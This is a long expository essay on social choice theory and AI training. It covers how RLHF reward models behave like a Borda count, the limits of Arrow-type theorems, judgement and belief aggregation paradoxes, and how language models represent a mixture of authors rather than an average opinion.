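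Harsanyi's theorem assumes that expected utility theory applies to the collective, and the economist Peter Diamond objected to this in 1967. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney. If giving it to either is equally good, then expected utility theory makes tossing a coin just as good as choosing one of them outright, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, so it doesn't cover people who disagree about facts as well as values.

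### Where the weights come from

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, even for someone who accepts its assumptions. If we double all of Nora's utilities and halve her weight, neither her choices nor the collective's change, so "equal weights" has no meaning without a common unit. The assumptions also allow a weight of zero. Ruling that out requires the further assumption that when one person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent, the collective shares that preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues take the weights as given and work out what follows, which is legitimate mathematically but doesn't answer the moral question of what the weights should be.

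Human writing might supply the missing information, because it contains more than rankings. Someone who writes that she took a smaller flat to live near a park reveals something about how much she values parks compared with space. From thousands of sentences by one writer, a good reader could learn a lot about the trade-offs that writer would make.

Comparisons between writers are much harder. Someone who calls a parking fine an outrage may not feel more strongly than someone who calls a famine regrettable, because word choice reflects habits of speech as well as strength of feeling. The amount people write is no better a measure, since someone who posts about taxes every day may care deeply about them or may just have free time. Yet a model that worked as an average author would weight people roughly in proportion to how much they had written, which has little to do with how much is at stake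 for each of them.

### Training on ratings works like a Borda count

Human ratings in post-training usually contain even less information about intensity. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model learns scores that fit these choices. The standard method, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, assumes that the probability of choosing answer a over answer b is

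P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where u(a) and u(b) are the two scores. The wider the gap between them, the more one-sided the choices should be. Each answer has one score for all raters, which is how such training comes to treat disagreement as noise.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this method ranks answers exactly as Borda points would. The proof assumes a finite list of answers, unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model free to assign any score to any answer. (It also includes a small penalty on extreme scores, so that a best fit always exists.)

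Among the five neighbours, red beats green in all comparisons and blue in 40% of them, for an average win rate of 70%. Blue averages 60% and green 20%, so the averages are proportional to the Borda points of 7, 6 and 2. Ignoring the small penalty, each colour's predicted average win rate at the best fit equals its real one, since otherwise changing that colour's score would improve the fit. A higher score means a higher predicted average, so red gets the highest score. The fitted model therefore predicts that red will beat blue 58% of the time, although only 40% of the neighbours prefer red to blue.

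*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) mentions that the Borda count is sensitive to near-copies of an option. If the neighbours added a second shade of green and everyone ranked it just below the first, red's lead over blue would grow from one point to three. Likewise, the answers developers happen to include in the comparisons can affect which of two other answers scores higher.

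Siththaranjan and colleagues also imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and find information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, a minor nuisance. For poorer students, that information could decide whether they can afford college. Reward learning gives it a low score because the majority prefers other content, whereas a sum of utilities would favour including it. The researchers point out that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous in other cases.

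Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Reward learning does recover it if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer. That might be true of deviations caused by careless clicking, but it is unlikely to be true of disagreement about values, where some answers divide people far more than others.

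They also tested reward models on a dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into harmful answers, the model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases, the one trained on the harmlessness ratings in 3.7%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%. The combined model was nearly as good as the helpfulness model at recognising helpful answers (68.2% against 72.6%), but its handling of harmful ones was a compromise that raters had not been told to make under either set of instructions.

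### How far Arrow's theorem applies to such training

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF, treating raters as voters and answers as candidates, and concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". But a reward model gives every answer a number, so its ranking is always complete and transitive. In the idealised case it ranks answers by Borda count, which avoids Arrow's impossibility result by giving up independence. The theorem shows that the reward model must give up one of Arrow's conditions, but not that alignment is impossible.

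Mishra also relies on Sen's theorem that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with letting each person decide their own private affairs. In Sen's example, a prude would most like nobody to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but would rather read it himself than have his lewd neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides whether he himself reads the book, nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it, and the neighbour reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the neighbour, so the ranking is circular.

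This conflict doesn't depend on independence, so giving up independence doesn't remove it. Mishra's example, however, doesn't produce this conflict. One rater ranks three descriptions of a political party "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". The choices Mishra derives from their rights reproduce the second rater's ranking, which doesn't contradict anything the two raters agree on.

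Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, are more cautious about comparing RLHF to voting. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists usually assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF the possible answers are practically unlimited, each rater sees only a few, and the reward model must also score answers that nobody has rated. Dai and Fleisig therefore restate some of the classical conditions before applying them. For example, their version of unanimity covers unseen answers and raters, and can ignore differences too small to matter. An and Du similarly call results like Arrow's "suggestive but not directly dispositive".

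Ranking by Borda points never puts an answer above one that everyone prefers, but a reward model with a limited form can. Ge and colleagues proved this in 2024 for models whose scores are a linear function of an answer's features, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts. In their example, everyone agrees which of two almost identical answers is better. The difference is so small that getting it wrong adds almost nothing to the model's training loss, so the model instead fits disputed comparisons between answers that differ more.

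Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the problem can still occur with somewhat more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some simple neural networks. They treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, so an answer could be worse by every principle and still get a higher score. For linear models, they prove that unanimity holds under some further assumptions if the comparisons are equally long and cover all directions in the feature space evenly, but the model can still go against majority preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead changes the training method, which reduces violations of both unanimity and pairwise majority but doesn't eliminate them.

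It is less clear how often majority cycles arise among raters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. That can't hold for every population, because with random rankings of three options the probability never exceeds 8.8%, however many people take part. Cycles are far rarer among real voters. They may be more common among raters, who compare answers to all kinds of prompts, with far more possible answers than there are parties on a ballot. A reward model's scores wouldn't reveal a cycle, because they always form a ranking.

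## Averaging judgements, probabilities and values together

In writing, people often declare that something is wrong or guess how likely it is, rather than rank options. Averaging such opinions raises problems of its own.

### Majorities on unrelated questions

Ana, Ben and Carla disagree about whether eating meat is wrong, whether doctors may help dying patients end their lives, and whether rich countries should take in more refugees. Ana answers yes, yes, no; Ben answers yes, no, yes; and Carla answers no, yes, yes. Two of the three say yes to each question, so the majority view is yes, yes, yes. None of them holds that view, although someone could hold it without contradiction because the three questions are logically independent.

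*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) showed that when people vote on three questions separately, the winning combination of answers can have fewer supporters than any other. With two questions, at least one person must support both winning answers, because two majorities of the same group always overlap, but the overlap can be small. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both Clinton's budget and NAFTA, a trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. According to Brams and colleagues, only 18% of members voted for both, while 36% voted for NAFTA alone and 32% for the budget alone.

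They also examined the ballots of about 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County who voted on 28 propositions in 1990. Nobody had voted for the winning side in the county on all 28. This is unsurprising, because 28 yes-or-no answers can form about 268 million combinations, and the voters could have used fewer than 1% of them. One person's answers to 28 questions may well be unique, so the fact that nobody shares an average in every detail is a weak criticism of it.

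A mismatch on a few related questions is more informative. Three of the propositions were about borrowing money for environmental purposes. The county's majorities voted yes, no, yes, but fewer than 6% of voters had chosen that combination, while 26% had voted yes on all three and 25% had voted no on all three. Many voters apparently favoured or opposed such borrowing in general, and the combined result reflected neither view.

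Ana, Ben and Carla's answers follow the same pattern as the earlier answers about poverty, freedom and nature. There, the majority's three yeses formed a cycle because the questions compared the same three options. Brams and colleagues prove that every majority cycle is a case of their paradox if we treat each comparison as a separate question. The same vote counts can therefore produce either a contradiction or a consistent view that nobody holds, depending on how the questions are connected.

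Even a consistent majority ranking may be one that nobody holds. In another of their examples, three people rank four options BACD, CABD and DABC. The majority ranking is ABCD, but none of the three holds it or even puts A first. A may still be a good choice, since everyone ranks it second.

### When one answer follows from others

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla now discuss fish farming. They agree that it is wrong if hurting animals for food is wrong and farmed fish feel pain, but acceptable otherwise. They disagree about the two premises, one moral and one factual.

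| | Is hurting animals for food wrong? | Do farmed fish feel pain? | Is fish farming wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person reasons correctly, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion. An average author that gave the most common answer to each question would contradict itself in the same way.

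The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this problem in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Each point may be accepted by two of three judges while only one judge accepts both, so a majority finds the defendant not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the discursive dilemma. They point out that the connected questions may come up months apart. A party might decide by majority vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then have to vote in September on whether to cut other spending.

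Majority voting isn't the only rule with this problem. List and Pettit consider rules that turn each person's judgements on a set of propositions into one collective set. The propositions include at least P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". Each person's judgements are complete (for every proposition, they accept it or its negation), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from what they already accept). The rule should meet three conditions:

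- *Universal domain.* It gives a result for every possible combination of such individual judgements.
- *Anonymity.* The result stays the same if people swap their sets of judgements.
- *Systematicity.* The collective judgement on a proposition depends only on which people accept that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.

List and Pettit proved that, for two or more people, no rule meeting these conditions always gives a collective set of judgements that is complete, consistent and deductively closed.

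To prove this for an odd number of people, suppose three of them hold the judgements of Ana, Ben and Carla, and the rest form pairs in which one person accepts both P and Q and the other rejects both. Then P, Q and "not both" all have the same number of supporters, so by anonymity and systematicity the group must accept all of them or none. If it accepts all of them, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, a proposition the group does not accept. For an even number of people, suppose half accept "P and Q" and half reject it. The group must then accept both "P and Q" and its negation, or neither.

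The theorem covers majority voting among an odd number of people and rules that require two thirds or unanimity. Its most debatable condition is systematicity, which List and Pettit call demanding. Like Arrow's independence condition, it requires the rule to settle each question using only people's opinions on that question. It also requires the rule to treat all propositions alike, although someone might reasonably want to use one method to settle whether fish feel pain and another to settle whether hurting them is wrong. Other theorists soon proved more general versions of the result.

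### Deciding the premises or the conclusion

Ana, Ben and Carla can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion from them. They would then condemn fish farming, although two of them think it acceptable. They could instead vote only on the conclusion and accept fish farming, but then they would have no collective view of the reasons.

Voting on the premises can even produce a conclusion that every voter rejects. In an example from List and Pettit, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each thinks the sacrifice worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each accepts two of these premises and doubts a different one, so every premise wins a majority. Together, the premises commit the workers to a sacrifice that all three oppose.

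It may also be unclear which propositions are the premises. Someone who feels sure that fish farming is acceptable, and less sure about animal pain, could reason backwards and give up a premise. Moral philosophers often argue like this, rejecting a principle because it implies that something is wrong when it seems plainly innocent. Anyone who adopts a rule that always starts from general principles is therefore taking a side in a dispute about how to reason.

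The problem does not arise when an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all to one side of those who reject it. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, so the collective view is consistent and somebody holds it. This resembles Black's result for single-peaked preferences. No such line exists in the fish-farming example, because Ana would have to stand between Ben and Carla to fit the answers about the premises, but at one end to fit the answers about the conclusion.

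A group could also stay consistent by requiring very large majorities. For k propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one, it is enough to accept only what more than (k − 1)/k of the people accept. Fewer than 1/k of them then reject any given proposition that the group accepts, so the people who reject at least one of these propositions can't include everybody, and at least one person accepts everything the group does. For three propositions, the threshold is two thirds, which is also the limit for the majorities in a circle of three options. For a hundred propositions, it is 99%. The group would still condemn killing innocent people, but it would have no view on most disputed questions. List and Pettit think most groups working this way couldn't get anything done.

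### Averaging degrees of belief

The contradiction about fish farming disappears if we average probabilities instead of taking a majority vote on each claim. If we count each yes as 1 and each no as 0, the average is 2/3 for each premise and 1/3 for the conclusion. These numbers are consistent, since a person could give a probability of 1/3 to both premises being true, 1/3 to only the first and 1/3 to only the second. The contradiction arises only when we round each average to a yes or a no.

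Linear averaging does this in general. If person i gives an event E the probability Pᵢ(E), the average is

P(E) = w₁P₁(E) + w₂P₂(E) + … + wₙPₙ(E),

where the weights w₁ to wₙ are at least 0 and add up to 1. The result always obeys the laws of probability. For example, if two events can't both happen, each person's probability that one of them will happen is the sum of that person's probabilities for the two events, and so the averages add up in the same way.

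Linear averaging can change how events are related. Suppose Olga gives a probability of 0.8 to her city's new tram line opening on time, and the same to its new library. Paul gives each 0.2. Both think the two events are independent, so news about the tram wouldn't change their estimate for the library. Each can therefore multiply the separate probabilities to get the probability that both will open on time.

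| | Tram on time | Library on time | Both on time | Library on time, given that the tram was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olga | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| Paul | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.5 |

The averaged probability of both events is 0.34, whereas it would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the events were independent under the averaged probabilities. Suppose the tram line opens on time. Someone who had adopted the averaged probabilities would now give the library a probability of 0.34/0.5 = 0.68. But Olga still gives it 0.8 and Paul 0.2, so the mean of their current opinions is still 0.5. The result therefore depends on whether we average before or after learning that the tram line opened on time.

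0.68 makes sense for someone who doesn't know which of the two is the better judge. A punctual tram line is four times as likely if Olga is right as if Paul is, so it raises the weight on her opinion from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers the weight on his to 0.2. The new average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A language model that infers from the context which author is writing shifts its weights in the same way. But if the weights were equal only because Olga and Paul deserve an equal say, a punctual tram line would be no reason to change them. The averaged probabilities are coherent, but they link the two events, even though the one thing Olga and Paul agreed on was that the tram line's punctuality is no evidence about the library.

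Geometric averaging avoids this problem. For each possible outcome, it multiplies Olga's probability by Paul's and takes the square root, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Each of the four combinations of the tram line and the library being on time or late then gets 0.25, so the events remain independent, and news about the tram line leaves the library's probability of being late at 0.5. One drawback is that if Paul were certain that the tram line would be late, the average would also give that a probability of 1, however unlikely Olga thought it was.

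### When unanimous beliefs are wrong

In the simple case where everyone gives an event and its opposite the same two probabilities, both kinds of average keep those probabilities. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), written in 1997, gives an example in which keeping them is a mistake.

Suppose 5% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball and put it back, and neither sees what the other drew. An observer, who has seen neither ball, asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even (none or two). The number is even only if both balls are the same colour, so someone who drew a black ball will say 95% and someone who drew a white ball will say 5%.

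Suppose both say 5%. The average is also 5%, but the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. The two people will reach the same conclusion once they hear each other's answers. Until then, each has drawn a sensible conclusion from half the evidence, and averaging their conclusions doesn't combine that evidence. The same can happen when writers form opinions from different experiences. It matters less if they explain what they saw, since a reader can then combine the evidence directly.

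### Combining beliefs with values

Decisions usually depend on both beliefs and values. Harsanyi's theorem covers only people who agree about the probabilities. When people disagree about both probabilities and values, it seems natural to average their probabilities and utilities separately and let the group choose the option with the highest expected utility under those averages.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, found that combining beliefs and values separately generally conflicts with respecting unanimous preferences. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on individual beliefs and its values only on individual values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that everyone shares, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another available one. They proved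 that under these conditions the group's beliefs must be those of one person.

In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) studied the problem without assuming that the group combines beliefs and values separately. If there are only probabilities to combine, weighted averaging is the only solution. For full preferences, he required the group to follow expected utility theory and satisfy Arrow's unanimity condition (the Pareto principle). Under some technical assumptions about how much people differ, the only rules that meet both requirements give the group one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. A stronger version of the principle, under which the group must prefer an option if at least one person does and nobody prefers the alternative, rules out these too. Other rules may exist if the technical assumptions fail.

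A small case shows where the trouble comes from. Olga expects the mayor to be re-elected and would rather the city turned an empty plot into a park than a car park. Paul expects the mayor to lose and would rather have the car park. Under one plan, the city builds the park if the mayor wins and the car park if the mayor loses, and under the other it does the reverse. The first plan's advantage in expected utility is

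[P(win) − P(lose)] × [u(park) − u(car park)].

For Olga both factors are positive, and for Paul both are negative. The product is positive either way, so both prefer the first plan, and by the Pareto principle the group must prefer it too. The group's two factors must therefore have the same sign. The group can agree with Olga about both the election and the plot, or with Paul about both, but not with her about one and him about the other. If Olga and Paul disagree by equal amounts, simple averaging makes both factors zero, and the group is indifferent between the two plans even though both people prefer the first. In Mongin's framework, there are infinitely many such cases whenever two people's probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes differently.

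### The duel and spurious unanimity

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, doubt that a group should always follow unanimous preferences. In their example, two gentlemen are considering a duel that one of them will not survive. For each, winning has a utility of 1, no duel has 0 and losing has −5. Each believes that he has at least an 85% chance of winning. At 85%, his expected utility from the duel is

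0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10,

which is better than 0, so both men want to fight. But they can't both be right, because their chances of winning must add up to 100%, and each needs a chance of more than 5/6 for the duel to be worth the risk.

Under the Pareto principle, the group should prefer the duel, since both men do. Averaging their utilities and beliefs gives the opposite result. Whoever wins, one man gets 1 and the other −5, an average of −2, so the duel is worse than no duel whatever the group believes about who will win. With the men's stated beliefs, a weighted average would favour the duel only if the same man got more than 97% of the weight on utilities and nearly all the weight on beliefs. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a similar conflict among experts in 1968, and he thought the averages were the better guide.

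Mongin calls an agreement like this spurious unanimity, because the people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. His own example is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to bring a flood of goods and people that will end the old way of life, and they welcome this. The rest expect only a little extra convenience and want to keep the old way of life. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an observer shouldn't treat this as a reason to build it, because a preference counts only through the reasons behind it, and here those reasons conflict. The observer may still decide that the bridge is a good idea, but has to judge what it will do and whether that is desirable.

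Gilboa and colleagues turn this reply into a positive result. They require the group to be indifferent between two options when everyone in it is, but only if everyone also agrees on the probability of every outcome of those options. Under their version of expected utility theory, a group meets this requirement exactly when its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with weights that add up to 1, and its utilities are a weighted sum of individual utilities. Ruling out negative weights or a dictator takes further conditions. So a group can average both beliefs and values coherently if it is willing to overrule some unanimous preferences.

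Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a different restriction. Unanimity counts only if some single belief, held by everybody, would justify each person's preference. No belief does this for the duel, since it would have to give both men a chance of winning above 5/6. Trades based on different tastes would pass the test, and the economists see nothing wrong with them, because "tastes cannot be wrong".

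*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the 2004 condition can still force a group to follow preferences that its members would abandon if they pooled what they knew. In Mongin's urn example, both people think there is a 5% probability that the number of white balls is even, so the condition applies to bets on it, and any average of their beliefs is also 5%. The group would therefore bet against an even number, although its members' combined evidence proves that the number is even.

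Spurious unanimity can also arise when people agree about the facts. In a second version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will both end the traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. The group Mongin calls the cynics welcomes the end of tradition and dislikes the convenience, because richer people would demand more political influence. The sentimentalists regret the end of tradition and welcome the convenience. Suppose each group gives 3 to the consequence it likes and −1 to the other. Both groups then value the bridge at 2, which is also the average. But each consequence has an average value of 1, so the averaged values support the bridge because both consequences are good, a view neither group holds. Mongin thinks an observer who supports the bridge has to side with either the cynics' reasons or the sentimentalists', since nobody can endorse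 both.

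## What a language model learns from many authors

Developers train a language model to predict text rather than giving it a list of rankings or probabilities to combine. The way they score its predictions determines how it handles disagreement among authors.

### Why prediction doesn't produce a mean opinion

At every point in a training text, the model's loss is −ln q, where q is the probability it assigned to the word that follows. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.01 gives 4.6. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss, called the cross-entropy.

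Suppose that in the town that disagrees about its speed limit, half the residents post "The speed limit should be 30" and half post "The speed limit should be 50". A model that gives each number a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. If it gives the average, 40, a probability of 0.1 and the other two 0.45 each, the loss rises to 0.80. If it gives 40 a probability of 1, the loss is infinite, because it gives zero probability to what everyone wrote. A program that outputs a single number to minimise squared error would output 40, but the language model learns that half the posts contain 30 and half contain 50.

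The same holds for any list of possible next words. Let p(x) be the share of passages in which word x follows a given context, and q(x) the model's probability for it. The model's loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by

Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)].

The extra loss can't be negative. For any positive number z, ln z is at most z − 1, so the sum of p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)], which is the extra loss with its sign reversed, is at most the sum of q(x) − p(x), which is 0. The extra loss is zero only if q(x) equals p(x) for every word. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) applies this to every position in a text. An ideal predictor therefore reproduces the distribution of its training text in each context, including all the disagreement in it.

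Real models only approach this ideal, and the result covers only contexts that occur in the training text. If a survey question never appears there, the training objective doesn't determine the model's answer, which depends on how the network generalises.

### How the context changes the weights

If each text has one author, the distribution of text is a weighted sum over authors:

P(text) = w₁P₁(text) + w₂P₂(text) + … + wₙPₙ(text).

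Here Pᵢ(text) is the probability that author i writes that text, and wᵢ is author i's share of the training passages. This is the same linear average used to combine Olga's and Paul's probabilities, applied to texts instead of events. Riechers and colleagues state it for sources of any kind. When the sources are authors and the training program draws passages at random, authors are weighted by how much of the training text they wrote rather than equally. Developers also change the weights when they remove some websites from the training text or repeat others.

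Once there is a context, it shifts the weights towards the authors who were likely to write it:

new wᵢ = wᵢPᵢ(context) / [w₁P₁(context) + … + wₙPₙ(context)].

Suppose Rosa writes 90% of the posts on a local forum and Tom writes the rest. Rosa begins 1% of her posts with "The hospital needs more beds", and Tom begins 20% of his that way. When a post begins with that sentence, the odds that Rosa rather than Tom wrote it are 0.9 × 0.01 to 0.1 × 0.2, so the probability that Tom wrote it rises from 10% to 69%. The next sentence is "Higher taxes should pay for them", which follows in 10% of Rosa's posts that start this way and in 50% of Tom's. The probability that Tom wrote the post is now 92%.

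If a model predicts as well as possible, its predictions must agree with the formula, even if it doesn't store a list of authors or carry out the calculation explicitly. Riechers and colleagues checked this by training small networks on artificial data. In one experiment, half the sequences mentioned a Mr. Dursley and half a Mr. Wonka. After seeing a name once, the trained network predicted it confidently from then on.

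Other sources take longer to identify. In another experiment, each sequence recorded the tosses of one coin from a bag of coins with different biases. Suppose three coins land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, and the sequence comes from the fair one. Before the first toss, the ideal prediction for heads is 50%, which is correct for that coin. After one head, it rises to 58%, because the head is evidence for the 75% coin. The networks' predictions shifted in the same way, so their loss on fair coins first rose and then fell. When the bag holds a very large number of different coins, the remaining avoidable loss only halves each time the number of tosses doubles. Two authors who use the same words and differ only in how often they express certain opinions are more like these coins than like Mr. Dursley and Mr. Wonka.

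### Three authors and three questions

Condorcet's rankings illustrate the difference between an average author and a mixture of authors. In the earlier example of poverty, freedom and nature, suppose each of the three rankings has one author and all three authors have equal weight. Two of the three put poverty before freedom, two put freedom before nature, and two put nature before poverty.

Suppose the person asks each question in a new conversation, and the model samples its answers. Each answer is then yes with probability 2/3, independently of the others. Three yeses have probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, and three noes have probability (1/3)³ = 1/27. Only these two results are circular, so the answers form a circle with probability 8/27 + 1/27 = 1/3. Two yeses and a no, with probability 12/27, always give one author's ranking. One yes and two noes, with probability 6/27, give a consistent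 ranking that none of the authors holds. A model that always gives the most likely answer answers yes every time, so its answers always form a circle.

If the person asks all three questions in one conversation, an average author's odds stay the same, but an ideal mixture takes its earlier answers into account. If it first puts freedom before poverty, only the author who ranks freedom first, nature second and poverty third fits that answer, so the other two answers follow. If it puts poverty before freedom, two authors remain, with equal weights. They disagree about the second question, so the second answer identifies one of them and determines the third. The mixture therefore gives each author's ranking a third of the time and never gives a circular one.

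| Way of answering | One author's ranking | Consistent, but nobody's ranking | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, sampled in separate conversations | 4/9 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| Either model, likeliest answer in separate conversations | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average author, sampled in one conversation | 4/9 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| Ideal mixture, sampled in one conversation | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two kinds of model behave identically across separate conversations, so a researcher who finds that a model contradicts itself between conversations can't conclude that it has averaged its authors' opinions. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, make a similar point about using models to imitate people. If a prompt describes someone by a few traits, many different people fit it, and two runs may add conflicting details. Kang and colleagues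 don't count this as an error, since each run has continued with a different kind of person. To keep the same person, the experimenter has to include the new details in the context of later questions.

### One author drawn by lot

Within one conversation, the ideal mixture's answers have the same probabilities as if someone had picked one author at random at the start and asked only that author. Social choice theorists call this rule a random dictatorship. Nobody has to pick the author in advance, because each sampled answer rules out some of the possible authors or lowers their weights.

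As with the five neighbours, drawing one person's ranking avoids circles, and it also has an advantage over voting. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options and no ties in anyone's ranking, such draws, called random dictatorships, are the only methods that give nobody a reason to misreport their preferences and never choose an option when everyone prefers another. A language model weights the draw by how much each author has written, so people can still gain influence by posting more often, though not by lying about their ranking.

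The rule is poor at compromise. With the earlier rankings BACD, CABD and DABC, it would never put A first, although the majority ranking does. In the town with the speed limits, the model would recommend 30 km/h in half its conversations and 50 km/h in the other half. Someone whose views horrify nearly everyone would also have complete control over a small share of conversations.

Within a single conversation, then, an ideal mixture of coherent authors is consistent, and some real person shares its views. But this doesn't give the model a value system of its own, because it gives different rankings to different users and nothing in the training objective makes one of those rankings the model's.

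### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), the computer scientist Jacob Andreas tested whether a network could learn to separate authors without labels. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the propositions contradict each other. Each type writes roughly a third of the articles, and each article lists things its single author believes.

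Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained an LSTM on them. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text one item at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. None of the articles identified its author. When Andreas sampled new articles from the trained network, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. These are close to the proportions of the three types in the training data. An average author would have mixed propositions from both sets in nearly every article.

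He then used a simple linear classifier to identify which type of author had written an article from the network's hidden state at the fifth item. It was 98% accurate on articles not used to train it, which may be close to the best possible result. If the two sets are equally large and share no propositions, one O-type article in 16 starts with five propositions from the same set, and even a perfect classifier would misjudge it. Such articles would make up about 2% of the total.

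Andreas also tested whether the network used this information when it wrote, by setting the initial hidden state to its average over A-type articles. The network then produced A-type propositions 89% of the time and O-type propositions the rest of the time. So the representation of the author controlled the text, though not perfectly.

The O-type authors matter most for the claim about coherence. The network reproduced their views as faithfully as it did the other authors', including the contradictions. Learning to tell authors apart prevents contradictions that come from combining different people's views, but not those within one person's views.

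As Andreas says, this encyclopedia is far simpler than real text, since people don't write lists of random facts. He also discusses results from ordinary writing. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether a reviewer was pleased, and predicted positive or negative ratings with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Although reviewers often disagree, the network didn't write lukewarm reviews as a compromise between them. However, whether a reviewer is pleased with a product is much less to infer than a value system.

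### Groups of truthful and untruthful writers

No author in a large collection of text covers every subject, so a model must often predict what someone would say about a topic it has never seen them discuss. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models do this by grouping authors. Under this persona hypothesis, truthful sources share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can use these features to recognise text from such a group and then continue it truthfully, even on a new topic.

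Joshi and colleagues first tested this on Alpaca, an assistant model, with questions about common misconceptions. A classifier could predict from Alpaca's internal state, after it had read a question but before it answered, whether the answer would be true, with up to about 70% accuracy. They then trained Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that were factually unrelated. An automated judge rated 39% of its answers as truthful before this training and 74% afterwards, while human judges rated 32% as truthful before and 58% afterwards. Training on false answers had the reverse effect, and training on ordinary quiz questions didn't help. Since the training answers contained hardly any facts that would help in the test, Joshi and colleagues think the training made Alpaca draw on a different group of writers, which it couldn't have done if it had learned only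 an average of all its authors.

To test whether the structure of the training text was responsible, Joshi and colleagues created artificial arithmetic data. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, an operator might have addition as its true meaning and subtraction as its false one, so applying it to 3 and 2 gave 5 or 1, respectively. Each equation included the name of the agent that produced it. In one version, some agents used the true meanings at least 80% of the time for every operator, and others at most 20%. In the other version, each agent was truthful about different operators, so the true equations had no common source.

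They trained small networks on both versions and left out some agents' equations for one of the four operators. In the first version, the network predicted that an agent that had been truthful about three operators would be truthful about the fourth, and that an untruthful agent would remain untruthful. In the second version, its predictions showed no clear pattern. It even predicted false answers from the agent with the best record, because the agent most similar to it was wrong about the missing operator. The network had seen the true meaning of every operator in both versions, so the pattern was absent in the second because the truthful agents did not belong to a group.

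In a further test, classifiers could read both the true and the false result from the network's internal state just before it answered, each far more accurately than the result of an unrelated operation. The network apparently computed both results and then selected one based on the agent, rather than merging the two opinions into one.

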